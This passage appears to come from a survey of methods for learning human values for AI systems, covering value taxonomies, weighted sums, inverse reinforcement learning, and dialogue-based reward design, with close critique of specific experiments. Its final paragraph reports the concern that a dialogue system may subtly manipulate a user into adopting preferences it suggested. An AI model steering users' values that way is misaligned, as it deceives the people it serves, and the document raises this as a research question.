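The fairness example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. Its first users, a community of single mothers, wanted to discourage members who ask for help and never offer any, so they took fairness to mean balanced give and take. That meaning didn't suit a community that supports older people, who mostly ask for help without volunteering. There, fairness came to mean an even division of the work among the volunteers. The taxonomy puts both meanings under "fairness" and gives each its own property. The first property compares a member's requests with her offers, and the second measures how far the distribution of tasks is from equal.

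Properties can change while the idea above them stays the same. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app at first compares a member's requests with the number of times that member has helped. Members who volunteer but are never picked then can't ask for help, so the community starts counting offers instead. A property can also be written incorrectly. The published formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which would reward the members the mothers were worried about. This must be a slip, but software would apply the formula as written.

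To score a community on fairness, they multiply the degree to which it satisfies each property by the property's importance, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property (importance 1) to degree 0.5 and the workload property (importance 0.5) to degree 0.9, so its score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2 = 0.475. With these importances, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, so scores from different taxonomies are not comparable.

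So the value itself also contains a weighted sum. Ruth and Owen could share a taxonomy that has "by need" and "by work" under fairness, and attach opposite importances to the two. Unlike a list with need and work as separate values, the taxonomy keeps the word they both use, and they can see exactly where they disagree. But somebody has to write the taxonomy. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people concerned to agree on the ideas and engineers to define the properties. They also say that existing learning methods don't deal with structures this complex. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest combining taxonomies with their own model in future work.

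### Values that people won't trade

Some evidence suggests that real preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of three values (time, cost and comfort) to the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, using the same weights for everyone. It reproduced about 81% of the choices. A neural network of the same design reproduced about 96% when it was free to score routes without regard to the values. This gap is large, though part of it may come from fitting noise.

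Adding up the scores is probably not the main reason for the weaker fit to people's choices. When the researchers stopped enforcing agreement with the value comparisons, the weighted sum fit much better, reproducing about 90% of the choices, but its parts no longer matched their labels. The function labelled "time" agreed with only 64% of the comparisons about time.

A more basic objection to a weighted sum is that enough of one value can make up for a loss of any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises this in the training of AI systems, where a high enough score for helpfulness can offset a severe breach of safety. A weighted sum also misrepresents the gardener who would never ask a neighbour about her income.

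A very large weight on privacy can reproduce that person's choices in a limited setting. Suppose that fairness and privacy are the only values, that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and that two plans which differ in privacy always differ by at least 0.1. Any weight on privacy above 10/11 then guarantees that the more private plan wins. If smaller differences are possible, the weight has to be higher, and if they can be arbitrarily small, only a weight of 1 guarantees this. But a weight of 1 would wrongly imply that she is indifferent between two equally private plans even if one of them is plainly unfair.

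Long sequences make this worse, because a small gain that recurs a hundred times can outweigh one intrusion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead defends a non-Archimedean scale, on which no quantity of a lesser good adds up to the smallest quantity of a greater one. A simpler remedy is to rule out the plans that cross the line and apply the weights to the rest.

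Weighted sums can also miss compromises. Suppose a designer lists meeting need and rewarding work as two values. Dividing by need scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, dividing by hours scores 0 and 1, and a mixed plan scores 0.4 on both. Neither pure plan beats the mixed plan on both, and a committee that wanted to neglect neither value might well choose it. But with weights that sum to 1, the mixed plan always totals 0.4 and one of the pure plans always totals at least 0.5, so no weights select the mixed plan. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* states more generally that linear weights can't recover policies in the non-convex parts of the Pareto frontier, the set of options where a gain on one value requires a loss on another.

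How much this matters depends on where the scores come from. Scoring the mixed plan at 0.6 on both values would leave both rankings unchanged and make it the top choice under equal weights. A method that learns the gaps between scores together with the weights may find such scores, as long as they also suit everyone else who shares the grounding, but a method that takes its scores directly from hours or litres of fuel can't adjust them.

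### Options that people can't compare

A weak order can't represent the answer "I can't compare them". The records that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use allow ties, but a tie means that two options are equally good. If Joan thought two plans were exactly equally good, adding a bag of beans to one would make her prefer it. If she couldn't say whether an intrusion into her neighbours' privacy was worse than leaving some of them short of food, she still couldn't say after a bag of beans was added to one of the plans.

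According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), learning from preferences is reliable only if people always have a preference between two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* attributes the problem to researchers' data collection methods, which generally force people to choose and can thereby make a fully rational person look irrational. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that human preferences may be incomplete but expect software agents to be at least locally coherent.

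*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that if values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, a system has no correct weights to find. This objection is stronger against a designer who wants to know how much privacy ought to count than against one who wants to predict Joan's vote. Weights can summarise the trade-offs Joan makes without being correct in Berlin's sense. However, if she does not make those trade-offs at a stable rate, a learning method will still return weights, but they will describe her badly.

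One possible repair is to keep a range of weights for each person and count an option as better only if every set of weights in the range ranks it higher. A traveller whose range included both Lena's weights and Sam's couldn't compare P with Q, and making Q slightly more comfortable wouldn't change that, just as the beans didn't help Joan. The software would then sometimes make no recommendation, which seems right when the person has no preference.

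### Weights that shift with context

The model so far gives each person one set of weights, whatever the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tested a similar assumption by comparing people's answers to a general questionnaire about values with the values they prioritized in concrete situations. The general profiles captured broad differences between people but only weakly recovered their priorities in particular situations, and the order of the values varied by topic. Some of the mismatch may come from using a language model to translate the situational answers into the questionnaire's categories. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) likewise describes values as enduring but priorities at a given moment as sensitive to context, and cites research in which asking people about their values changed those values.

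Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, respond by making the weights a function of the context c:

A_j(c, e) = w_1(c) A_1(e) + … + w_m(c) A_m(e)

The grounding stays the same in every context and for everyone in the society. If Lena had her usual weights on business trips and Sam's weights on holiday, she would take P for work and Q for leisure, but what she means by speed or comfort would stay the same in the model.

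Weights that can vary freely will fit almost anything. If the time of day is part of the context, a model could give Lena one set of priorities at 9:00 and another at 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights and, where possible, expressing the link between context and weights in a form people can interpret, such as rules. They presented the model as a proposal at an AAAI summer symposium and had not yet implemented or tested it.

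A person's choice can also change while their weights stay the same. If hungry members come forward on their own, division by need scores higher on privacy, so Joan changes her vote even though she cares about privacy as much as before. A system given only her votes might record a new context with a lower weight on privacy, whereas a value comparison would show that the score had changed.

The contextual model also cannot represent the uHelp case, where the meaning of fairness changed from one community to the next. Osman and d'Inverno handle it by giving each context its own importances within the taxonomy, so the community that supports older people sets the importance of both give-and-take properties to zero. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave for future work groundings that vary with the context or the agent.

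## Learning meaning and importance from comparisons and behaviour

A designer using the model has to find the alignment function for each value and the weights for each person. In their 2026 paper on individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimate these in two stages. First, experts compare courses of action on one value at a time, and a neural network learns an alignment function that reproduces their answers. Then an algorithm keeps those functions fixed and searches for the weights that best explain a particular agent's behaviour. A designer can also use one stage without the other, for instance by taking the alignment functions from a questionnaire and learning only the weights.

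The method assumes that somebody has already listed the values that matter in the domain. It also assumes that everyone in the society understands those values in nearly the same way, so one grounding can serve for all, which rules out Ruth and Owen's committee. Finally, it assumes that agents act on their values and that other motives only break ties. This last assumption is a strong one to make about real people. If Lena takes a slow road every morning because her son's school is on it, the algorithm can account for the detour only by giving speed a lower weight and cheapness or comfort a higher one. It would make the same mistake if she were avoiding a dangerous junction and nobody had put safety on the list.

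### What the best behaviour leaves out

Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would make that behaviour the best available. This method might seem to suit the first stage as well as the second, because a system with enough examples of people behaving as fairly as possible should be able to work out what they count as fair.

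Inferring a reward function from behaviour is difficult because many reward functions make the same behaviour best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A function that assigns the same reward to everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever an observer sees. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Two functions that differ in substance can also make the same behaviour best in the one environment where the observer watched.

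More data of the same kind may not identify the true reward function. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data, even if it is infinite. A system that only has to find the best behaviour can use any function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Matching the best behaviour isn't enough for a grounding, which ranks all the options, including the ones nobody would choose.

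Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who can take action *a*, *b* or *c* and always takes *a*. Any function that gives *a* the highest score fits the observations, which don't show whether *b* is better than *c*. Similarly, if Ruth always divides the crates by need when she is trying to be fair, an observer learns that she puts need first, but not that she thinks the logbook fairer than alphabetical order.

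This missing part of the ranking matters when values conflict. Once Joan has rejected division by need for the sake of privacy, she might be left with the logbook and alphabetical order. If neither intrudes on anyone, her vote depends on which is fairer, and demonstrations of perfect fairness wouldn't show that. The option with the highest weighted total often isn't the best on any single value, so a system must often compare options that are second-best or worse on each value.

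Clean demonstrations would also be hard to find, because people rarely act on fairness alone. A designer can at least ask about fairness alone.

### Fitting a function to value comparisons

Each record in the first stage contains two courses of action, τ and τ′, and an expert's grade y between 0 and 1 for how much better τ serves the value, with 0.5 for a tie. The network takes a description of a state and an action and returns a reward. Adding up these rewards gives a score for the whole course of action, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into p, the network's prediction of y. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predictions fit the answers:

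L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and the sum runs over all N comparisons for that value.

Suppose an expert's answer is 0.8 and the untrained network scores both courses equally, so p is 0.5. This comparison adds 0.69 to the sum. Its contribution falls to 0.50 when p reaches 0.8 and rises to 0.64 if p overshoots to 0.95. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the expert's answer.

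In one training step, the algorithm draws a batch of comparisons, computes p for each, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single comparison, the slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two scores is p − y. In the example the slope is −0.3, so the step widens the gap in favour of τ. It does this mostly by raising the rewards for actions that occur only in τ and lowering those for actions that occur only in τ′, since actions common to both cancel out. Over thousands of overlapping comparisons, the network can learn rewards for single actions even though the experts judge only whole sequences. The formula for the loss is the version to implement, because the pseudocode in the preprint by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues omits the minus sign and would make the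 predictions worse at every step.

Graded answers are necessary because the weights in the second stage depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. If experts only named the better course, y would always be 0 or 1, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so it would not determine how large the gap should be. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that with exact grades, the learned scores can differ from the true ones only by a constant, provided the network can represent the true function, training reaches the lowest possible loss, and a chain of comparisons connects all the courses of action.

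That proof covers only the courses of action in the data. For all others, the researchers prove a narrower result. If the true reward is a weighted sum of k observable features, comparisons among k + 1 well-chosen courses determine it completely, because there are k unknown weights and one unknown constant. In practice nobody knows beforehand whether the reward has this form or which courses to choose, so the researchers expect to need far more courses.

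The source of the grades is less clear. Few experts could say that one evacuation was 0.8 more professional than another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having people rate each course of action on a scale and putting the ratings into the same formula. A lead of one point would become a y of 0.73, and a lead of four points would become 0.98. But this assumes that a point represents the same amount for every value. If the raters used the whole scale for fairness and only the middle of it for privacy, the gaps in fairness would be too large. The second stage would compensate by giving fairness too little weight, so a difference in rating habits would look like a difference in priorities.

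The researchers also suggest pooling several people's answers into one consensus grade. If the grade were the share of people who favoured each option, it would confuse disagreement among them with how much the options differ in fairness. Two of the three committee members think that division by need is fairer than division by hours, so y would be 0.67. The network would then learn that division by need is slightly fairer, which no committee member thinks.

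### Finding the weights behind an agent's behaviour

By the second stage, every action in every state has a known reward for each value, and the only unknowns are two or three weights. Inverse reinforcement learning works much better here than it would in the first stage. A constant reward function is ruled out unless every value is constant. The system also doesn't have to learn the ranking of inferior options from the agent's choices, because the alignment functions already contain most of that information.

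Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a version called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It assumes that an agent is more likely to take an action the more future reward the action promises, with the probability growing exponentially, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The algorithm first counts how often the agent takes each action in each state. It then picks random weights, combines the values into one reward, and computes how often a simulated agent with that reward would take each action in each state. It compares the two sets of counts, adjusts the weights and simulates again. The adjustment to the weight of value i is

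w_i ← w_i + λ Σ (μ(s, a) − μ̂(s, a)) R_i(s, a)

where μ is the real agent's count for action a in state s, μ̂ is the simulated agent's count, R_i is the reward for value i, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. The sum runs over all states and actions. It equals the difference between how much of value i the real agent accumulates and how much the simulated agent does. If the real agent's behaviour serves comfort better than the simulated agent's does, the weight on comfort goes up.

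Suppose Lena can choose only between routes P and Q, and takes P on 57 of 100 trips. With equal weights, Q scores slightly higher, so the simulated Lena takes P on only 49 trips. The algorithm multiplies the shortfall, 0.08, by P's score minus Q's score on each value. Before the factor λ is applied, the adjustments are +0.04 for speed, −0.04 for cheapness and about −0.01 for comfort. The algorithm keeps adjusting the weights until the simulated Lena also takes P 57 times.

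The system may not learn Lena's actual weights, which were 0.7 for speed, 0.1 for cheapness and 0.2 for comfort. Weights of 0.78, 0.22 and 0 predict the same 57 trips but would mean that she doesn't care about comfort. Only trips with a different choice of routes could distinguish the two sets of weights.

The simulation also requires a model of the environment that specifies which states follow from which actions. A road map is enough for simulating a driver, but an equally complete model of a burning building would be much harder to get.

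### Firefighters with a difficult grounding

The first of two tests simulates a firefighter in a high-rise building who acts on the values of professionalism and proximity. The published version has five actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment, and 400 states. Each state combines the intensity of the fire, the number of people in the area, the equipment, and the firefighter's health and knowledge of the situation.

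The reward rules listed in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' preprint make the groundings hard to learn. Containing a fire scores 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, but −1 for both if there is no fire. Evacuating people scores 1 for proximity if there is anyone to evacuate, while its score for professionalism falls by 0.2 with each level of fire intensity. Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated scores −1 for both values. The network has to learn these exceptions from grades for sequences of 50 actions.

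For each value, the researchers generated 10,000 graded comparisons from a pool of 9,000 sequences. The simulated agents that produced these sequences acted at random 80% of the time and otherwise did what was best for the value, so the data included many examples of bad firefighting, which expert demonstrations would lack. The researchers ran the experiment ten times.

The learned rewards for single actions were less accurate than in the road test. To check whether this mattered, the researchers took 1,000 random pairs of sequences and compared how the learned and true reward functions ordered each pair under several sets of weights. The orderings agreed in 98.7% to 99.5% of cases. Errors on single actions probably mattered less when the rewards for up to fifty actions were added together.

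In the second stage, the researchers simulated six agents, from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism. The algorithm recovered every weight to three decimal places when it used the true alignment functions, and to within 0.002 when it used the learned ones. Together, the learned functions and weights predicted 99.2% to 99.6% of the agents' preferences between random pairs.

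These results depend a lot on ideal conditions. The algorithm received each agent's policy, the exact probability of every action in every state, instead of a record of its actions. This is equivalent to an unlimited number of observations. The agents also chose their actions by the same exponential rule that the algorithm assumes. An observer of real firefighters would see a limited number of fires, and agents with different weights can behave similarly. Raising the weight on professionalism from 0.4 to 0.6 increased an agent's average score for professionalism only from 4.53 to 4.64. A few dozen fires might well not be enough to tell those two agents apart.

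High accuracy also doesn't show that the system has learned what firefighters mean by "professionalism". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a task in which poor knowledge of the building should make evacuation less professional, but the rule in the preprint subtracts 0.1 from the score when the firefighter's knowledge is good. This may only be a misprint, but a network could learn either version equally well, and a test that compares the network with the rule it learned from could not detect the error.

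### Correlated values on the road

The second test uses 714 segments of Shanghai's road network. It keeps efficiency and sustainability, which again stand for travel time and fuel consumption, and adds comfort, which scores lower on faster roads. For each value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated 7,000 graded comparisons from a pool of 2,500 trajectories.

The first stage was almost perfect. The learned functions ordered all the test pairs correctly with each of ten sets of weights. But the task was much easier than the firefighters', because each value was one of the network's three inputs (fuel consumption, comfort cost and travel time) and the network only had to learn which input to use.

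In the second stage, ten simulated drivers always took the best route according to their weights. The algorithm found weights that reproduced their routes exactly in every run, apart from ties, but these weights often differed from the drivers' own. The table lists six of the drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
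|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The researchers attribute the errors to correlation between the values. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so moving weight from efficiency to sustainability hardly changes which route is best. If fuel consumption were exactly proportional to travel time on every road, only the combined weight of the two values would affect the choice of route, and no amount of driving data could show how a driver divided that weight between them. Comfort tends to conflict with speed, and the algorithm recovered the weight on comfort more accurately.

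When values are correlated, people who weigh them differently can be hard to tell apart by their behaviour, as the drivers in the first and fifth rows show. One doesn't care about sustainability at all, and the other cares about it as much as about comfort and efficiency. Yet over 1,000 sampled trajectories, their average scores on each of the three values differ by at most 0.002, on scores with magnitudes between about 5 and 9.

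The learned weights for the fifth driver are nevertheless close to the true ones, though this may be partly luck. The algorithm starts from random weights, and the table gives averages over ten runs. If many sets of weights fit a driver's routes, each run may stop at a different set depending on where it started, and their average would tend towards equal weights. The researchers don't report how much the weights varied between runs.

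Correlation may not be the only cause. The drivers always took the best route, whereas the firefighters sometimes chose worse actions, more often when the loss was small. Those mistakes therefore give information about how close the options were. A driver who always takes the best route makes the same choices across a range of weights, even when the values are uncorrelated. The tests differed both in correlation and in whether the choices included mistakes, so they can't show how much of the problem each difference caused.

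The wrong weights can lead to bad recommendations, even though the predictions were at least 95% correct for all ten drivers. The test pairs came from the same road network, where fuel and time still go together. Suppose the city opens a route that is equally comfortable, gains 0.4 on sustainability and loses 0.1 on efficiency. The driver in the first row should avoid it, because she doesn't care about fuel and would lose time. But under her learned weights the gain is worth 0.059 and the loss 0.045, so a navigation system that used them would recommend the new route.

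Correlation did not harm the groundings in this way, because the first-stage comparisons dealt with fuel and time separately. To separate the weights as well, a system needs choices in which the two values conflict. It could watch which road drivers take when the cleaner one is slower, or ask them about such cases. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recommend active learning, in which the system selects the data it learns from, though mainly because fixed datasets may not capture a complex environment or values that change.

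A driver's priorities might also change during a trip. The researchers imagine someone who generally prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. The method would fit one set of weights to the whole journey, which might describe neither part well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separately proposed context-dependent weights, which would address this but add unknowns to a problem in which three weights were already too many to recover.

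### From simulated agents to people

No people took part in either test. The grades in the first stage came from a formula applied to the true scores, so the simulated experts never made a mistake or disagreed. The tests therefore show that the method can recover a value system of exactly the form it assumes, at least when the values are not strongly correlated. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results apply to real data.

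The time experts would need for the first stage would be a serious obstacle. The firefighter test used 20,000 comparisons for its two values. If an expert needed a minute to compare two sequences of 50 actions, which seems optimistic, the answers would take more than 330 hours. The researchers acknowledge that this would limit real training data, and they want to make the first stage less demanding. They conjecture that data for the second stage would be relatively easy to collect, because people reveal their value systems by what they do. This is plausible for car journeys, but only if people choose their routes mostly for the values on the list. They add that these records may be sensitive and need privacy guarantees, and that a biased choice of participants could distort what the system learns.

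This group has come closest to human data in its work on the Swiss train travellers. The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied to them in the 2025 paper on societies needs no graded answers, so it would take less effort to use. But each traveller made separate choices between journeys rather than a sequence of decisions in which one affects the next. A 2026 successor by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handles such sequences. It learns the groundings and the value systems of groups of agents together, and collects comparisons from the agents as it learns. Its two test environments were also synthetic.

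Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) carried out a counterpart of the first stage with people. They designed user studies in healthcare to find out what four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) mean in practice. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, this work infers alignment functions from the studies, which amounts to learning values from highly structured demonstrations.

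Oliveira (2025) investigates whether an AI system could learn altruistic behaviour by observation. The approach draws on evidence that the brain uses the same reward systems to learn from reinforcement and to learn a society's norms and values. But a system could learn to behave altruistically without separately representing what people mean by "altruism". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make a similar point about systems that learn one overall reward from human behaviour or feedback. Such a system may imitate Joan's vote perfectly, but its reward function has no separate part for fairness to compare with Ruth's.

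## Learning one person's meaning through dialogue

A person who compares two plans can usually say why she prefers one, and a system can learn as much from that one reason as from many comparisons. If Owen says a division is unfair because it ignores the Saturdays that one member spent watering, a system that can use the sentence learns which feature of the plan he is judging. Otherwise it would have to infer that feature from his choices among many plans that differ in many ways at once.

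*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system that collects such reasons in a conversation. It learns what one user means by one value word, so it doesn't have to assume that a whole society shares that meaning. An earlier account of the system, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives more detail and differs on a few points that affect how to read the results.

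### From a few explained examples to a reward model

The user begins by naming a value; she might type that she wants an agent to act respectfully. In the paper's main example, the agent moves around a six-by-six grid that contains apples and garbage. It owns one quarter of the grid as its orchard, and three other agents own the rest. It gets a reward for picking apples and none for collecting garbage, so nothing discourages it from taking its neighbours' apples.

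The system can show the user only a handful of its more than 1,000 recorded runs, so it looks for runs that differ from each other. It encodes each run as a list of numbers and applies k-means clustering, which divides the runs into k groups so that each run lies as close as possible to its group's average. It then shows the user a video of the run nearest to each average. For each video, she says in one to three sentences whether the agent acted respectfully, and why.

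A language model receives her explanations and a text version of each run, with letters on a grid standing for agents, apples and garbage. It produces a guess about which features she is relying on and a list of others she could consider. For instance, the guess might be that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and the list might include whether the agent picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples. She replies to both. If her idea of respect has changed, she can judge the first runs again.

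Blair and colleagues give three reasons for this step. Knowing the features helps the system judge runs unlike those the user has seen. Thinking about alternatives helps her clarify what she wants. And a suggestion can bring up a feature that matters to her but did not occur in the first few runs.

Next, the system looks for the runs it is least sure about. The language model receives the whole conversation and a new run τ, and assigns a probability to each of the two labels, "respectful" and "disrespectful". If p(1|τ) is the probability of "respectful" and p(0|τ) the probability of "disrespectful", the uncertainty is

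U(τ) = 1 − |p(1|τ) − p(0|τ)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The system shows the user the run with the highest uncertainty, adds her explanation to the conversation and recalculates the uncertainties. It repeats this until no run in the pool has an uncertainty above a set threshold.

The finished reward model is a language model with the entire conversation in its prompt. It gives a run τ a reward of 1 if p(1|τ) is greater than p(0|τ), and 0 otherwise. The model's parameters don't change, so everything the system has learned about the user is in the conversation, where she can read it. Because the model judges a whole run at once, it can apply rules that depend on the order of events, such as "collect the garbage before eating an apple".

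The uncertainty formula measures only the language model's uncertainty. Suppose a user thinks it respectful to enter a neighbour's orchard to clear garbage, but the model labels every trespass disrespectful with high confidence. The formula would never trigger a question to her about such a case, and she could correct the label only if the subject came up earlier. The output is also much coarser than an alignment function, because a reward of 0 or 1 sorts runs into only two ranks.

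### What 21 people meant by respect

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people from the University of Waterloo, aged 18 to 39. To save time, they allowed each participant one chance to revise the first judgements and one round of questions about uncertain runs. Seven participants took the chance to revise. The conversation lasted 16 minutes on average. Afterwards, all participants labelled the same 50 runs, and the researchers set 20 of these aside for testing.

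Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for larger groups, was 0.336 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. (The 2024 version gives 0.336 in its results, but both 0.23 and 0.336 in its discussion.) From the conversations, the researchers identified 12 features that people used to judge respect. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own quarter. Others included taking apples from someone else's orchard, getting in another agent's way, wandering aimlessly, and entering an orchard while its owner was gone. Some participants considered it respectful for the agent to enter a neighbour's orchard if that neighbour had entered the agent's first.

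Nearly every participant described respect differently, even though the setting was only a small grid with apples and garbage. One participant used a single feature and three used seven each. Of the 210 possible pairs of participants, only one pair used the same set of features. On average, two participants shared about 36% of the features that either of them used. Participants also combined features differently, some by ranking them and others by attaching conditions.

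To test how well the system captured each description, the researchers had it label the 20 test runs and compared its labels with the participant's own. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the runs a participant called respectful and on the runs she called disrespectful. The labels were unevenly split, and a model that always gives the more common label scores only 50% on this measure. The system scored 68% on average, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective exchange. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 5 to 13 percentage points.

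It isn't entirely clear what the weaker version lacked. In 2024, Blair and colleagues wrote that it used only the explanations people gave before reflecting, in which case it also lacked the explanation of the uncertain run. In 2025, they wrote that its examples came from both rounds of sampling. The later description fits better with the four examples per person that both accounts report for each system. The accounts also differ on the language model, with GPT-4 Turbo producing the guesses about features in the earlier one and GPT-3.5 used to implement the system in the later one. All the scores are identical, so these are presumably the same experiments. Both models are now several generations old, and current models might do considerably better than 68%.

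More seriously, the comparisons don't show how much of the 68% depends on the individual. A language model can apply the general meaning of "respectful" before anyone talks to it. Blair and colleagues don't report its score with the word "respectful" and no conversation, or with another participant's conversation in the prompt. If Owen's conversation predicted Ruth's labels as well as her own did, the system would have learned what people commonly mean by the word rather than what Ruth means by it.

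The study compared the system with small neural networks that learned from labels alone. Separate networks, each trained on 30 labels from one person, averaged 59%. A single network trained on all 630 labels scored 48%, which is no better than guessing.

### Different meanings or noisy labels

Low kappa alone can't establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that people interpret respect in fundamentally different ways and that noise doesn't explain the low agreement. If all 21 participants had the same idea of respect, half the runs satisfied it, and each person mislabelled about one run in five at random, kappa would be roughly the same. That error rate seems high for people who had just spent a quarter of an hour on the subject, but some of the 50 runs may have been hard to judge. The simplest check is to show people some runs twice, as Marti and colleagues did with pairs of animals, but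 Blair and colleagues' procedure includes no repeats.

The networks provide better evidence, because the pooled network did worse than the separate ones. If people differed only through random errors, the errors would partly cancel out across 630 labels, and the pooled network should have done at least as well.

The pooled network did worse than disagreement can easily explain. A kappa of 0.336 means that people agreed well beyond chance about which runs were respectful, so a network that learned what they agreed on should have beaten guessing. It may have had too few examples to learn from. Everyone labelled the same runs, so the 630 labels cover at most 50 different examples of behaviour, and more labels for the same run don't show the network any new behaviour. The network may also have defaulted to predicting the more common label, which would score about 50% whatever people mean by respect.

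People may also have differed in strictness. Two participants could share a grounding and order the runs identically from least to most respectful, yet label many of them differently because one objects to a single step into a neighbour's orchard and the other only to the theft of apples. Asking which of two runs is more respectful would separate strictness from meaning, which yes-or-no labels can't do.

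The explanations are probably the best evidence that meanings differed, because random error doesn't make one person talk about boundaries and another about garbage. But the researchers took the features from conversations in which the system had suggested different ones to different people, which may account for some of the variation. People also leave out what they take for granted, as the students who listed examples of values did. Some difference in meaning seems very likely, but the study doesn't show how large it was.

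### Driving dilemmas

The other study had nine participants, also from Waterloo. They judged scenarios from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must either continue or swerve, killing different people or animals. Participants agreed more than in the orchard study, with a kappa of 0.460. Eight of the nine considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Only one went back to revise the first judgements.

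| | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Driving (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue system | 68% | 65% |
| Version without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% from numbers, 67% from images |
| One pooled network | 48% | 77% from numbers, 77% from images |

Pooling clearly helped the networks that learned from images of the scenarios. When the networks received 26 numbers describing each scenario instead, the separate networks did slightly better, but the gap is too small to mean much. Reflection again seemed to help, though with nine people the confidence interval for the 12-point gain runs from 4 to 27 points. The networks trained on 30 labels per person mostly beat the dialogue system, which had six examples. Blair and colleagues claim in a chart caption that their approach consistently outperforms the others, but that doesn't match these figures.

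Blair and colleagues conclude from this contrast that personal models are worth building when people disagree and each can supply only a few examples, while pooled models do well when people mostly agree and data is plentiful. This is plausible and fits the results for images.

The contrast is weaker evidence that respect is more personal than the ethics of driving, because people in the two studies answered different kinds of question. The questions in the orchard study were about one value. Those in the driving study were about what the car should do, which is an overall comparison, and people can give the same answer for different reasons, as Owen and Joan do. The networks' tasks differed too. The 26 numbers used in the driving study included how many would die and whether the crossing was legal, the two considerations that people mentioned most. The orchard networks received only the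 positions of agents, apples and garbage, and would have had to infer a rule like "garbage before apples".

The driving study also showed a limit of any method that relies on explanations. One participant reported deciding three or four of the hardest dilemmas on "first instinct" or "vibes". A record of choices includes such judgements, but a conversation about reasons can miss them or, worse, lead the person to invent a reason.

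### Discovering a meaning or creating one

Many participants in the orchard study started with simple definitions of respect, such as staying in one's own quarter, and ended with more complicated ones. In interviews, at least five said that the system's guesses and suggestions had led them to clarify or revise what they meant. Two of them narrowed what they considered, and two others thought about respect in new ways. At least one participant heard the suggestions but kept their original view.

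Blair and colleagues regard this as a strength. They follow psychologists such as Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who argued that people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences, partly while answering the question, rather than report ones they already have. Probably no one arrived at the laboratory with a settled view of respectful apple picking. Ruth and Owen may be in much the same position if they have never had to divide ten crates among thirty members.

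But if the dialogue helps create the meaning, the accuracy scores are harder to interpret. Participants labelled the test runs after the conversation, so the labels reflect the definitions they ended up with. A model that relied on someone's first explanations and captured her original meaning perfectly would still lose points if she later changed her mind. Some of the 9-point gain may therefore have come from people shifting their definitions towards the description in the conversation, rather than from the description getting closer to what they already meant. Collecting labels both before and after the conversation would have helped to separate the two effects.

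Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that after a long exchange between a user and an AI system, it is hard to tell preferences the user would have reported herself from options the model suggested and she accepted. Her satisfaction may mean that the system understood her or that it subtly manipulated her. They direct this objection at methods that store values as unstructured text, and a reward model that consists of a conversation is a clear example.

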